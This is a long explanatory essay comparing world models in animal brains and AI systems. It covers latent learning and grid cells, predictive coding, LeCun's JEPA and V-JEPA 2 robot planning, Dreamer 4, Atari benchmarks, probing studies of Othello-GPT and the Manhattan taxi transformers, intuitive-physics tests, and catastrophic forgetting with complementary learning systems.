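In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik found that rats can learn in this way. They put hungry rats through a maze with 14 junctions once a day. Rats that always found food at the end made steadily fewer wrong turns, while rats that never found any improved only a little. A third group first found food on day 11, and on day 12 they made about as few errors as the rats that had been fed all along. Getting out of the maze may have been a small reward, but that hardly explains such a sudden improvement. The rats had evidently learned the layout earlier but had no reason to use it, which Tolman called latent learning. He later proposed that rats form a "cognitive map".

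Neuroscientists have since found cells that could make up such a map. A place cell in the hippocampus fires when the animal is in one particular spot. A grid cell, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fires at many spots that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Pezzulo and colleagues explain that the grid system tracks position by adding up the animal's movements. It therefore contains something like a transition rule, which updates the position according to the action.

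The best evidence that rats use the map to look ahead comes from recordings that Adam Johnson and David Redish published in 2007. When a rat paused at a junction, its place cells fired as if it were running down one arm of the maze and then the other. We would expect these "forward sweeps" if the rat were trying out both options in its model, but the recordings don't prove that it based its choice on the sweeps. The hippocampus also replays past routes during rest, which probably helps store memories.

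The same system also seems to represent things other than places. In one experiment that Pezzulo and colleagues describe, rats held down a lever while a tone changed in pitch and let go when it reached a target. Some cells that act as place or grid cells in a maze fired at particular pitches. In another, people learned how competent and how popular some fictional characters were, then made judgments comparing them. Each comparison corresponds to a line on a chart of competence against popularity. Activity in the entorhinal cortex rose and fell six times as the direction of the line went through a full circle, which is the pattern a triangular grid would produce. When monkeys choose between gambles, their brain activity shows a similar pattern for the size and probability of rewards.

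This suggests that the brain may reuse its spatial map for abstract planning. Brain scans combine the activity of a huge number of cells, though, so a sixfold rhythm is only indirect evidence of grid cells. These experiments also used tasks with one or two smooth dimensions, which suit a map particularly well, and it's less clear how a grid would help with a task like planning a wedding.

Simple animals may need much less. When researchers held roundworms still, the worms' neurons kept producing the patterns for crawling forwards, reversing and turning. Pezzulo and colleagues interpret this activity as a minimal model of the worm's own movements, with little information about the outside world.

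### Does the brain send only its errors?

The best-known theory of how the brain might learn and run such a model is predictive coding, in which each level passes on only its prediction errors. In the version that Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published in 1999, a level receives input x and holds a guess r about what caused it. The connections W turn that guess into a prediction, Wr. The level then corrects its guess:

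e = x − Wr

r_new = r + η(Wᵀe − d)

Here e is the error in predicting the input, d is the difference between r and the value predicted by the level above, and η sets the size of the correction. The guess therefore has to fit both the input and the prediction from the level above.

With single numbers and no level above, suppose x is 10, W is 2 and r starts at 3. The prediction is 6 and the error is 4. If η is 0.1, the guess rises by 0.1 × 2 × 4 = 0.8, to 3.8, and the error shrinks to 2.4. After another correction it is 1.44, and the guess eventually settles at 5, where the error is zero. Over a longer period, the level also adjusts W in proportion to e × r, so that its first guesses improve. Pretraining also reduces prediction errors, but it does so by changing the weights. A trained language model doesn't revise its guesses by this rule as it reads. (Some researchers also train artificial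 networks by predictive coding.)

As written, the rule explains perception but not action. To predict what a movement will do, the brain must also include its copy of the motor command in the prediction. Georg Keller and colleagues tested this in 2012 by letting mice run through a virtual corridor and suddenly freezing the scenery. Some neurons in the visual cortex responded strongly when the scenery froze but the mouse kept running, as they would if they signaled a prediction error.

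However, other researchers have proposed simpler explanations for results like this one. Tomaso Muzzu and Aman Saleem argued in 2021 that the neurons' ordinary tendency to respond more to certain kinds of visual motion could account for much of the response. A neuron may also respond weakly to an expected stimulus because repetition has made it less responsive.

In 2024, Jacob Westerberg and colleagues released brain recordings from mice and monkeys in an experiment that separated surprise from repetition. The animals got used to seeing the sequence A, A, A, B, and then occasionally saw A, A, A, A instead. The fourth A was surprising even though it was a repetition. Early sensory areas hardly responded to the surprise, though some higher areas did. This counts against the standard form of predictive coding, which requires error signals at every level, but not against the broader idea that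 brains predict, which has much better support than any particular theory of the circuitry.

### Why LeCun's design doesn't predict pixels

LeCun set out his alternative to language models in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. In this design, one module estimates the state of the world from the senses, and a short-term memory keeps track of it. A world model predicts what possible actions would do, a cost module scores the predicted outcomes, and an actor module searches for the actions with the lowest cost. Another module adjusts all of these to the task. Designers would fix part of the cost in advance, much like the inborn rewards in Byrnes's theory, and the system would learn the rest.

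LeCun says he spent ten years failing to train a world model the obvious way, by having it predict the next frame of a video. In an interview for Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, he gives the example of a pen balanced upright on your hand. You can predict that it will fall when you let go, but not in which direction. A network that has to predict every pixel will either produce a blur, the average of all the possible falls, or use much of its capacity on unpredictable details.

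His solution, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract representation instead. An encoder E turns what the camera sees now into a list of numbers, and also does so for what the camera sees next. A predictor P tries to get from the first list to the second:

loss = | P(E(now), action) − E(next) |

If the direction of the fall is unpredictable, the encoder can leave it out and keep only the fact that the pen falls.

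But the encoder could also leave out everything. If E gives the same numbers for every image, the prediction is always right and the loss is zero, although the model has learned nothing. Researchers call this representational collapse. Meta's V-JEPA 2 prevents this by using two copies of the encoder. Training adjusts one copy directly, while the other supplies the targets and its weights are a slow-moving average of the first copy's. The network therefore can't lower the loss by directly adjusting the target copy to make the targets easier to predict. A newer method, SIGReg, penalises the network unless its representations form a bell-shaped cloud spread evenly in all directions, so giving every image the same numbers is penalised.

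### What V-JEPA 2 did on robots

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip, and the network learned to predict the representation of the missing parts without any data about actions. They then froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video, along with the arm's movements. The videos included failures and had no labels for task or success.

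The robot plans by trial and error inside the model:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image and a photograph of the goal into representations.
2. The planner draws 800 random movements, and the model predicts the representation that each would lead to.
3. The planner keeps the movements that end up closest to the goal and draws 800 new ones similar to them. It does this ten times.
4. The robot makes the best movement, looks again and repeats the process.

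Assran and colleagues tried this on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data. They made ten attempts at each task in each laboratory and compared the results with those of Octo, a vision-language-action model that imitates human demonstrations.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
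| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Surprisingly, the robot was better at picking up a cup and placing it than at just grasping one. For the longer task, the researchers also gave it pictures of two intermediate stages, which probably helped. With only twenty attempts, chance could also have had a large effect on the results. The researchers also had to try different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

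These results are good evidence that a system can learn most of what a simple world model needs by watching video, with only a little experience of acting. That weakens the argument that it has to learn by acting from the beginning, as animals do. The results also give some support to LeCun's objection to predicting pixels. When Assran and colleagues planned with Cosmos, a model that generates video, computing each movement took 4 minutes, compared with 16 seconds for their own model, and the robot never managed to pick up and place anything. But they were apparently the first to try Cosmos for robot control, so a better version may well be possible. Their own model is also slow. At 16 seconds per movement, the 18 movements allowed for placing a cup take nearly five minutes.

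### Practising in imagination

A system can also use its world model to practise in advance, so it doesn't have to search before every movement. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) did this in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* with Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Its goal was to find diamonds, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The player has to gather wood, make better and better tools, and dig.

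Dreamer 4 trained in three phases and did not play the real game until it was tested. First, a transformer learned to predict a compressed version of the next frame from earlier frames and the player's actions, using 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It then learned to imitate the players and to predict when they would complete a task. Finally, it practised in simulated play, starting from scenes in the recordings and generating both the actions and their consequences. Reinforcement learning strengthened actions that turned out better than expected.

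In 1,000 test games of an hour each, the agent made a stone pickaxe over 90% of the time and an iron one 29% of the time. It found diamonds in 0.7% of the games, or about seven. No earlier agent had found diamonds after learning only from recordings. A vision-language-action model built on Google's Gemma 3, which had far more pretraining, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games and never found diamonds. Imagined practice helped most with the hardest steps.

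The agent had help with long-term planning from a fixed list of which item to get next, so it didn't have to work out that diamonds require iron. It also multiplied the value of future rewards by 0.997 for each step of delay, so at 20 steps a second, a reward 17 seconds away counted for only about a third as much as an immediate one. The world model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds. If the player turns away from a building for longer than that, the model may generate something else in its place.

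An earlier Dreamer learned from its own play instead of recordings. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every trained copy found diamonds within 100 million steps without any human data. But this version had a simpler set of actions for making tools, and 100 million steps of trial and error would be impractical on a real robot. Dreamer 4 is closer to what robotics needs because it learned most of what it knew from video without recorded actions. When it was trained with the actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, its predictions were over 80% as good as with all of them, on a scale where 0% means training with no actions.

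Dreamer 4 also poses a problem for LeCun's claim, quoted in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, that "the very idea of a generative model does not work in the real world". Dreamer 4's model generates video that is accurate enough to learn from. Minecraft isn't the real world, but Hafner and colleagues also trained the model on robot video, where people could steer a simulated arm to pick up objects or flip over a bowl. The researchers didn't test it on a physical robot.

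DeepMind's Genie 3, also from 2025, covers a much wider range of scenes. It turns a short description into a world that a user can walk around in for a few minutes. Hafner and colleagues say that models like this still make mistakes in the details of how objects interact, which makes them less useful for training agents. Genie 3 accepts camera movements and a single "interact" button, while building a wall in Minecraft takes a mouse and a full keyboard.

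### Learning Atari games in two hours

The strongest evidence that world models save data comes from Atari games. In the Atari 100k benchmark, an agent gets 100,000 decisions to learn each of 26 games, which is about two hours of play. The human tester practised each game for roughly as long before setting the comparison scores. Results are usually scaled so that 0% is random play and 100% matches the human.

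EfficientZero V2, which Shengjie Wang and colleagues presented in 2024, had a mean score of 243% on this scale and a median of 129%. Like DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaGo and MuZero, it plans by search. One network turns the screen into a state, another predicts the next state and the reward for each action, and a third estimates how good a state is and which moves look promising. Before each move, the agent simulates several promising actions with these networks, drops the weaker ones and looks further ahead along the rest. It then trains the networks to predict the search's results directly, so the next search starts from better guesses. Like JEPA, it also learns by making its predicted state match the encoding of what actually happened next.

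EfficientZero V2 used about 400,000 frames per game, whereas the curiosity-driven Agent57 needed billions. So in these games, as Byrnes would expect, a better algorithm closed much of the gap in sample efficiency without built-in knowledge of keys or ladders.

People still clearly outscore EfficientZero V2 at several games, including *Alien*, *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Seaquest* and *Private Eye*. In *Private Eye*, the player searches a town for clues and stolen goods and returns them. The human score is nearly 70,000, and EfficientZero V2 scored about 100. Rewards in this game are far apart, so looking a few moves ahead doesn't find any. The average scores also don't show how narrow the skill is, because researchers train a new network from scratch for every game. And the two hours of play don't include simulated moves. The method simulates many moves for every real one, so it uses extra computation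 to save data.

### How far ahead can they plan?

All these systems find it hard to plan far ahead, for two reasons that Assran and colleagues also give. First, small errors accumulate because each prediction builds on the one before. If every step has a 99% chance of being right, there is a 37% chance that a hundred steps in a row will all be right. Second, the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten options at each step, there are 100,000 plans of five steps and 10²⁰ plans of twenty.

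People avoid this by planning at several levels. Someone travelling to Paris thinks about the train first, and about how to open the front door only when they reach it. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) built a world model that plans in a similar way. Each level has its own representation and predicts twice as far ahead per step as the level below. The top level plans a rough route to the goal, and each lower level works out how to reach the next point on it. The researchers note that the cortex has a comparable hierarchy, in which higher areas represent things that change more slowly.

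In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal 18% of the time with one level, 39% with two, 73% with three and 63% with four. The three-level version also needed less computation for planning. Nobody specified what the network should keep at each level, but the higher levels kept the robot's position and did not retain the positions of its legs. LeCun's theory predicts this, because leg positions change too fast to predict far ahead.

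The same experiments exposed a flaw in the theory: JEPA keeps whatever is predictable, which isn't always what matters. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model on videos of real robot arms in many different rooms, its performance fell to zero because the encoder kept the easily predicted background and discarded the less predictable arm. They solved the problem by also training the model to infer which action had come between two successive states, which it can't do without representing the arm. This may offer some encouragement to those who believe that animals learn what matters by acting. So far, though, the researchers have only compared the plans for real arms with what human operators did, and haven't run them on a robot.

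### What has AMI Labs published?

*H-JEPA* is also the clearest scientific result so far from Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, the company LeCun co-founded after leaving Meta. AMI Labs announced in March that it had raised $1.03 billion (*Official launch*, 2026). In June it had about a dozen employees and no product, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In September, Begeek's *World models* (2026) described AMI and its rivals as still vague about what they would sell.

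*H-JEPA* lists AMI as an affiliation for all five of its authors, most of whom also list a university or research institute. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026), which tracks the company's research, says that most earlier papers by its staff were tied to previous employers. V-JEPA 2 is Meta's work. Other recent papers by people linked to AMI include LeWorldModel, a compact JEPA that learns its encoder and predictor together and serves as the first level of *H-JEPA*. Another applies the approach to financial data, and a third explains why simple next-step prediction can fail for robot control. This is a respectable amount of research for a company less than a year old, but it consists of prototypes, and most of the evidence comes from simulations or recorded data.

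### Are language models a dead end?

LeCun argues that intelligent action requires predicting the action's effects, and that language models can't do this. In an April 2026 talk, he said that choosing actions without such predictions "might be dangerous" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He told Gamble that language models work well for code and mathematics because reasoning in those fields is close to symbol manipulation. In other fields, he thinks real reasoning is a search through a world model, and that chains of thought are a very inefficient substitute.

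Language models may have learned a world model from text, though this is disputed. Even if LeCun is right that they lack one, it doesn't follow that scaling is the wrong approach, because world models seem to need it too. The best evidence comes from his former colleagues at Meta. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained world models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. Prediction errors fell so regularly as the models grew that a curve fitted to those with up to 2 billion parameters accurately predicted the errors of the larger ones.

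In simulated kitchens, models gained skills in order as training computation increased. They learned to move the arm to a target with about 10²⁰ training operations, and to move it while holding an object with about three times as many. They learned to get around an obstacle with between 10²¹ and 10²² operations, and none could push an object towards a target with fewer than about 10²². LeCun could accept all of this, since he objects mainly to what companies are scaling, not to scaling itself. Other world models show the same trend. Larger versions of the earlier Dreamer scored higher and needed less data, and World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) reports that the company's 3D world model improves with more computation.

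But scale wasn't enough by itself. When Zholus and colleagues trained the models to predict only two steps ahead, larger ones were often no better than smaller ones at getting around the obstacle. Performance improved steadily with size only after they trained the models on ten-step predictions. The encoder mattered too, because the predictor scaled well with an updated version of V-JEPA 2's encoder but not with the original.

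The largest model also had mixed results on a real robot arm. Given only a picture of the final goal, it grasped objects in 67% of attempts and lifted them in 50%, but picked them up and placed them in only 27%. The vision-language-action model π0.5 succeeded in 5%, 0% and 53% of attempts at the same tasks. The comparison is imperfect, because π0.5 received written instructions and had extra training on this type of robot, mostly on picking and placing. Still, a world model doesn't yet have a clear advantage over the approach that LeCun rejects.

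More computation may not change that soon. Zholus and colleagues estimate that their models have already learned most of what they can from 6,692 hours of recorded robot actions. The researchers expect further progress to depend on collecting more varied experience.

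## Do language models already contain a model of the world?

Developers don't build a world model into a language model, but it might learn one anyway. Critics argue that predicting the next token teaches a network only surface statistics, such as which words tend to follow which. Defenders reply that a model has to represent what a text describes in order to predict it well. Suppose someone in a story puts three coins in a box, takes one out and adds two more. A network that tracks the count will predict the final number better than one that has learned only which numbers are common in stories about coins.

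### How could researchers tell?

Correct answers are weak evidence that a language model contains a world model, because it can often produce them without tracking the state of the world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. Every column is a legal choice until it is full, so a program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, chooses a legal move in over 99% of positions.

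A better test is to look for the state of the world in the network's internal activity. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from this activity whether, say, a square on a board is empty. If the probe is accurate on new games, the activity contains that information. But the network may not use it, and a complicated probe may compute the answer itself.

Researchers can also edit the network's activity until the probe reports a different board, then let the network continue. If its next move suits the edited board, the network was using the information the probe reads. They can also test the network on cases unlike those in its training, where shortcuts tend to fail but a good world model can still work.

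### The board inside Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on the board game Othello, then probed and edited it. In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. They gave the network, Othello-GPT, no board or rules. It received games as lists of moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares where players can place a disc, and learned to predict the next move.

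Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time after training on 20 million games of random legal moves, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers excluded one of the four possible opening moves from the training games.

A probe could tell whether a square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. But simpler, linear probes were wrong over 20% of the time, so the more complex probe might have been computing part of the board state itself instead of reading it from the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg largely settled this in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), where they found that the network encodes discs as "mine" or "yours"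 instead of black or white. Because the players take turns, the code for a black disc changes with every move, so a linear probe works for "mine" but finds no consistent pattern for "black".

Li and colleagues then edited one square at a time in 1,000 positions and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if they had ignored the edit. The edits worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, so the network was probably not recalling similar games.

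The Othello result is strong evidence against the claim that next-token prediction can teach only surface statistics. But an Othello board is a tiny world, the moves completely determine its state, and the network learned only Othello.

### The impossible map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues tested transformers on a larger world, the 4,580 intersections of Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and wrote each ride as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained separate transformers on the shortest routes, on near-shortest routes that allowed for traffic, and on random routes. Nearly every turn the models predicted was legal. The model trained on the shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

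The researchers then sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one, forcing a detour. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. Its training routes averaged about 40 turns, so only around a third of rides would have included a detour. The model therefore seems to have failed almost every time it had to leave its planned route.

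Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the wandering model's routes. Some of its streets had physically impossible directions, and others would have needed flyovers to cross their neighbours. The researchers concluded that the transformers were very far from having learned the real map.

But a model can give bad directions for other reasons. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) probed and edited the same models.

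| | Shortest routes | Near-shortest routes | Random wandering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections that a probe identifies at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Streets that a probe recovers | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections where editing the taxi's position usually produces the right turn | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Rides without an illegal turn | 71.7% | 74.7% | 91.5% |
| Rides that succeed despite constant detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

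The wandering model, whose routes had produced the impossible map, contains an accurate map but can lose track of its position. The network stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. When the destination is still far away late in a ride, which was very rare in training, the signal for the current position becomes so weak that the model can mistake one intersection for another. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

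For the other two models, the original conclusion still looks right. They had learned little of the map and failed almost every ride when forced to make constant detours. Lack of data probably isn't the main reason, since the near-shortest routes provided 1.7 billion tokens. Efficient routes contain few wrong turns, so they taught the models little about what happens after one. The pattern is similar in Othello, where Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on random games coped with forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. However, the championship network had also seen far fewer games.

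This should worry defenders of language models, because people usually write with a purpose, more like championship players than random ones. Text from the internet is much more varied than taxi routes, but it may still leave out a lot of what happens when someone does something pointless. (Tolman and Honzik's unrewarded rats, which wandered through a maze for ten days, had the better kind of training.)

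### Can a transformer discover gravity?

The planets make a harder test, because a model can predict their movements without knowing why they move. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, even in systems it had never seen. The researchers wanted to know whether it had also learned Newton's law of gravity:

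F = G·m₁·m₂/r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the model further to predict the force on a planet from a small number of examples. Its predictions were poor, though the task should have been easy if it already represented masses and distances. They then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the model's answers, and it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they gave a simple learner the true masses and positions, the same method recovered Newton's law.

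Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformer had learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks. Their standard is demanding, though. Kepler would not have met it either, since he described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the failure to how the experiment represented space. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so the network had to learn from data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Even after 20 billion tokens, it had learned how the bins were arranged only roughly, so it lacked the accurate distances needed to calculate gravity.

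Liu and colleagues instead entered positions as ordinary numbers and added a little noise during training so that the model learned to recover from small errors. A transformer given 100 past positions then came to represent the orbit as Kepler did, encoding the dimensions of its ellipse almost perfectly. A transformer given only two past positions represented the gravitational force.

This result partly supports defenders of language models, because an ordinary transformer did come to represent the force. But it also weakens their general argument, because training favours whatever representation predicts best, which may not be the true cause. Here the ellipse gave better long-range predictions than the force. The network represented the force only after the researchers restricted it to two positions, a strong prior that left few alternatives. They decoded the force from the network but didn't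 edit that representation, so they haven't shown that the network uses it.

The example also matters for scaling because more data had brought little improvement, while small design changes made a large difference. Critics have long said that design matters in this way, but these changes came from thinking about physics rather than the brain.

### What do large language models represent?

The Othello, taxi and orbit models are small and each learned only one subject, but models trained on ordinary text also provide some evidence. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that they could use linear probes to estimate the latitude and longitude of places from the activity of Llama 2, Meta's language model, as it processed the places' names. Language models therefore pick up some geography, although reading coordinates from a network doesn't show that it can plan a journey.

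In 2024 Vafa and colleagues tested several language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues for a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same several arrangements possible, it often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other. GPT-4 is now very old, but this kind of inconsistency hasn't disappeared. Beckmann and colleagues cite 2026 research by Michael Lepori and colleagues, who found that language models can form a representation from information in the prompt and then fail to use it.

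*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, a 2026 paper, states the critics' view more broadly, describing transformers as "often reactive rather than truly predictive". The taxi study is a reason for caution, because a model can look merely reactive from the outside and still have a good map.

### How well do models predict everyday physics?

Babies look longer at events that seem impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. To test video models in a similar way, researchers show them a possible and an impossible version of the same event and measure which causes the larger prediction error. The first version of V-JEPA scored 98% on tests of this kind, where guessing would score 50%. According to *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026), earlier research found that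 models that generate pixels, and language models that accept video, scored close to chance.

These results supported LeCun's case, but a harder test, IntPhys 2, soon made the lead look less impressive. It adds moving cameras, changing shadows and more natural obstructions, according to *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025). When it came out in 2025, most models scored about 50%, while people were nearly perfect.

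People and models have much closer scores on Physion, which shows the first part of a simulated event and asks whether two objects will touch. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on top of V-JEPA 2 that scored 73.2% on 1,200 clips, while people scored 74.2%. V-JEPA 2 did better than people on scenes with linked objects (75.6% against 63.8%) and worse on falling dominoes (58.2% against 68.7%), where one event leads to another.

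People's majority answer differed from V-JEPA 2's on 26.4% of clips, whereas two halves of the human group differed on only 4.8%. Li and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on regularities in the visible scene than on simulating what happens next. That is plausible, but the evidence is correlational. People and the model also make mistakes on some of the same clips. Given their scores, they would disagree on nearly 40% of clips, rather than 26.4%, if their mistakes were unrelated.

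Luo, Yu and colleagues report the most recent results in *The Flip Test* (2026). They made pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes, such as a box just far enough onto a table to stay there and one just too far over the edge. A model solves a pair only if it gets both outcomes right, so guessing would score 25%. The best of 11 video generators solved 18.3% of the pairs. The generators did worse than chance because they usually showed the same outcome for both pictures.

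On pairs showing everyday scenes, the best video generator solved 31.3%, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon, a language model that accepts images, solved 87.3% by answering in words. Gemini's score is much higher than the near-chance results of earlier language models, although judging a still picture is a different task from noticing an impossible event in a video. *PhysicsMind*, a test published in January 2026, reports that GPT-5 correctly answered 70% of questions about levers and centres of mass.

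When Luo and colleagues stated the correct outcome in the prompt, the best video generator's score rose from 18.3% to 73.7%. It could usually draw the correct outcome when told what it was, but usually failed to predict it otherwise. In a passage quoted by Transformer, World Labs similarly says the output of interactive video generators, including its own, is limited to "what a viewer would see, not what is".

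LeCun can cite this result as another failure of predicting pixels. But it also counts against his view of language models, since Gemini predicted physical outcomes far better than networks trained to produce video. Gemini also learned from images, so its success doesn't show that text alone would have been enough.

### Can reasoning in text replace a simulator?

It's now hard to deny that language models know something about the world beyond word statistics. Critics have a better case when they object that this knowledge is partial and tied to particular tasks, and that the models have no separate simulator for planning. V-JEPA 2's planner can test possible movements in a world model before the robot moves. A language model instead uses the same network to store its knowledge of objects such as cups and to choose its next word.

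People may not have a separate simulator either. Some cognitive scientists think we predict physical events by running rough simulations in our heads, partly because our mistakes resemble those of a noisy simulation. Others think we make many of these judgments from visible cues alone.

A language model can make up for some of this by reasoning step by step in text. It can write down the current state, describe an action, work out the new state and continue from there, then do the same for another plan and compare the two. This works best when text can capture everything that matters, as it can for a chess position, a computer program or a proof, and less well when the outcome depends on a difference of a few millimetres.

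Even then, a model that can write and run code can avoid the problem. Luo and colleagues also used a series of simulated pictures that moved gradually past the tipping point. Gemini 4 Argon got 74.2% of these right when it answered directly, and over 99% when it first wrote code to measure the image. Adding a physics simulator changed only 4 of 761 predictions. The model's errors on these tasks evidently came mainly from inaccurate measurements rather than a lack of physics knowledge.

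So written reasoning with tools can be an excellent substitute when there is time for it. The version with the physics simulator took about ten minutes per picture, which is fast enough for planning an experiment but too slow for catching a falling cup. Each picture also tested only one event, while clearing a table takes a long series of actions, each of which changes the effect of the next.

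## How do brains keep learning, and can AI models do it?

A world model has to change when the world does. People update theirs throughout their lives, but frontier models mostly can't, because their weights stay fixed after training. Continual learning, which means learning from ongoing experience without losing earlier skills, is hard because any learner has to change easily enough to pick up new things, but not so easily that it loses old ones. Researchers call this the stability-plasticity dilemma.

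### How new learning erases old learning

Artificial neural networks usually change too easily. A network that learns one task and then trains only on another often abruptly loses the first, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989 in small networks that learned to add one to a number, then lost that skill as they learned to add two.

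A network with only two weights is enough to show the problem. Suppose it scores whether an animal can fly:

score = w₁ × (has wings) + w₂ × (is a penguin)

Each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Task A teaches the network that robins fly, so their score should be 1. Training sets w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at 0. Task B then teaches the network that penguins don't fly, so their score should fall from 1 to 0. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input. Both inputs are 1 for a penguin, so both weights fall by the same amount until the score reaches 0.

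| Training | w₁ | w₂ | Robin's score | Penguin's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robins only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Robins, then penguins only | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Robins and penguins mixed | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Learning about penguins has halved the robin's score. If the network then learned about ostriches in the same way, with a third weight for them, the robin's score would halve again to 0.25.

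The last row of the table shows that the network has room for both facts. It forgot because the examples came in separate blocks. Pretraining avoids much of this problem because developers shuffle the data, but no one can shuffle a lifetime of experiences in advance.

### Two systems that learn at different speeds

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain handles the dilemma with two memory systems, a theory known as complementary learning systems. In one of their simulations, a network that already knew about several plants and animals learned about penguins. Training on penguins alone damaged its other knowledge. Mixing penguins in with the old examples avoided most of the damage, but learning took longer. An animal can't always wait that long, since it may need to remember where a predator lives after one encounter. The theory therefore divides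 the work:

1. The hippocampus stores an episode after one or a few exposures. Only a small share of its neurons are active at a time, so similar episodes use mostly different neurons. If each memory activates a random 2% of the neurons, two memories have about 2% of their neurons in common. If each activated half, they would have half in common, and storing one would disturb the other much more.
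2. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus replays stored episodes, so recent experiences mix with older ones.
3. Each replay changes the neocortex slightly. Over many replays, it learns what the episodes have in common.
4. The neocortex can eventually support the memory with little or no help from the hippocampus. According to *A model of bi-directional interactions between complementary learning systems for memory consolidation*, the original trace fades quickly as new memories overwrite it.

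Replay thus gives the neocortex the mixed training that the penguin network lacked. But copying every detail of an episode would be a mistake, because many are coincidences. The model in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* transfers a memory to the neocortex only to the extent that doing so helps predict new situations.

### What happens without a hippocampus, or without replay?

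The theory owes much to Henry Molaison, a patient known for decades as H.M. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of his hippocampus on both sides, along with nearby tissue, to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could hold a conversation but couldn't form lasting memories of new events. He had also lost memories from the years before the operation, but his childhood memories seemed largely intact, as one would expect if the neocortex had already taken over the older memories. He could still learn some skills. Over three days he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although each day he didn't remember having tried it before.

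In animal experiments, researchers can control when the brain damage occurs. In 1992 Jeansok Kim and Michael Fanselow gave rats electric shocks in a chamber. The rats no longer feared the chamber if the researchers damaged their hippocampus a day later, but still feared it if the researchers waited 28 days.

Later evidence has complicated this account. Some patients with hippocampal damage also lose detailed memories of the distant past, and *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* notes that the hippocampus can stay involved for longer than the original theory suggested. Memories also seem to lose detail and keep the gist as they move to the neocortex. The neocortex can sometimes learn quickly, too. In 2007 Dorothy Tse and colleagues found that rats that already knew where several flavours of food were hidden could learn the location of a new flavour in one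 trial. Two days later they no longer needed the hippocampus to remember it.

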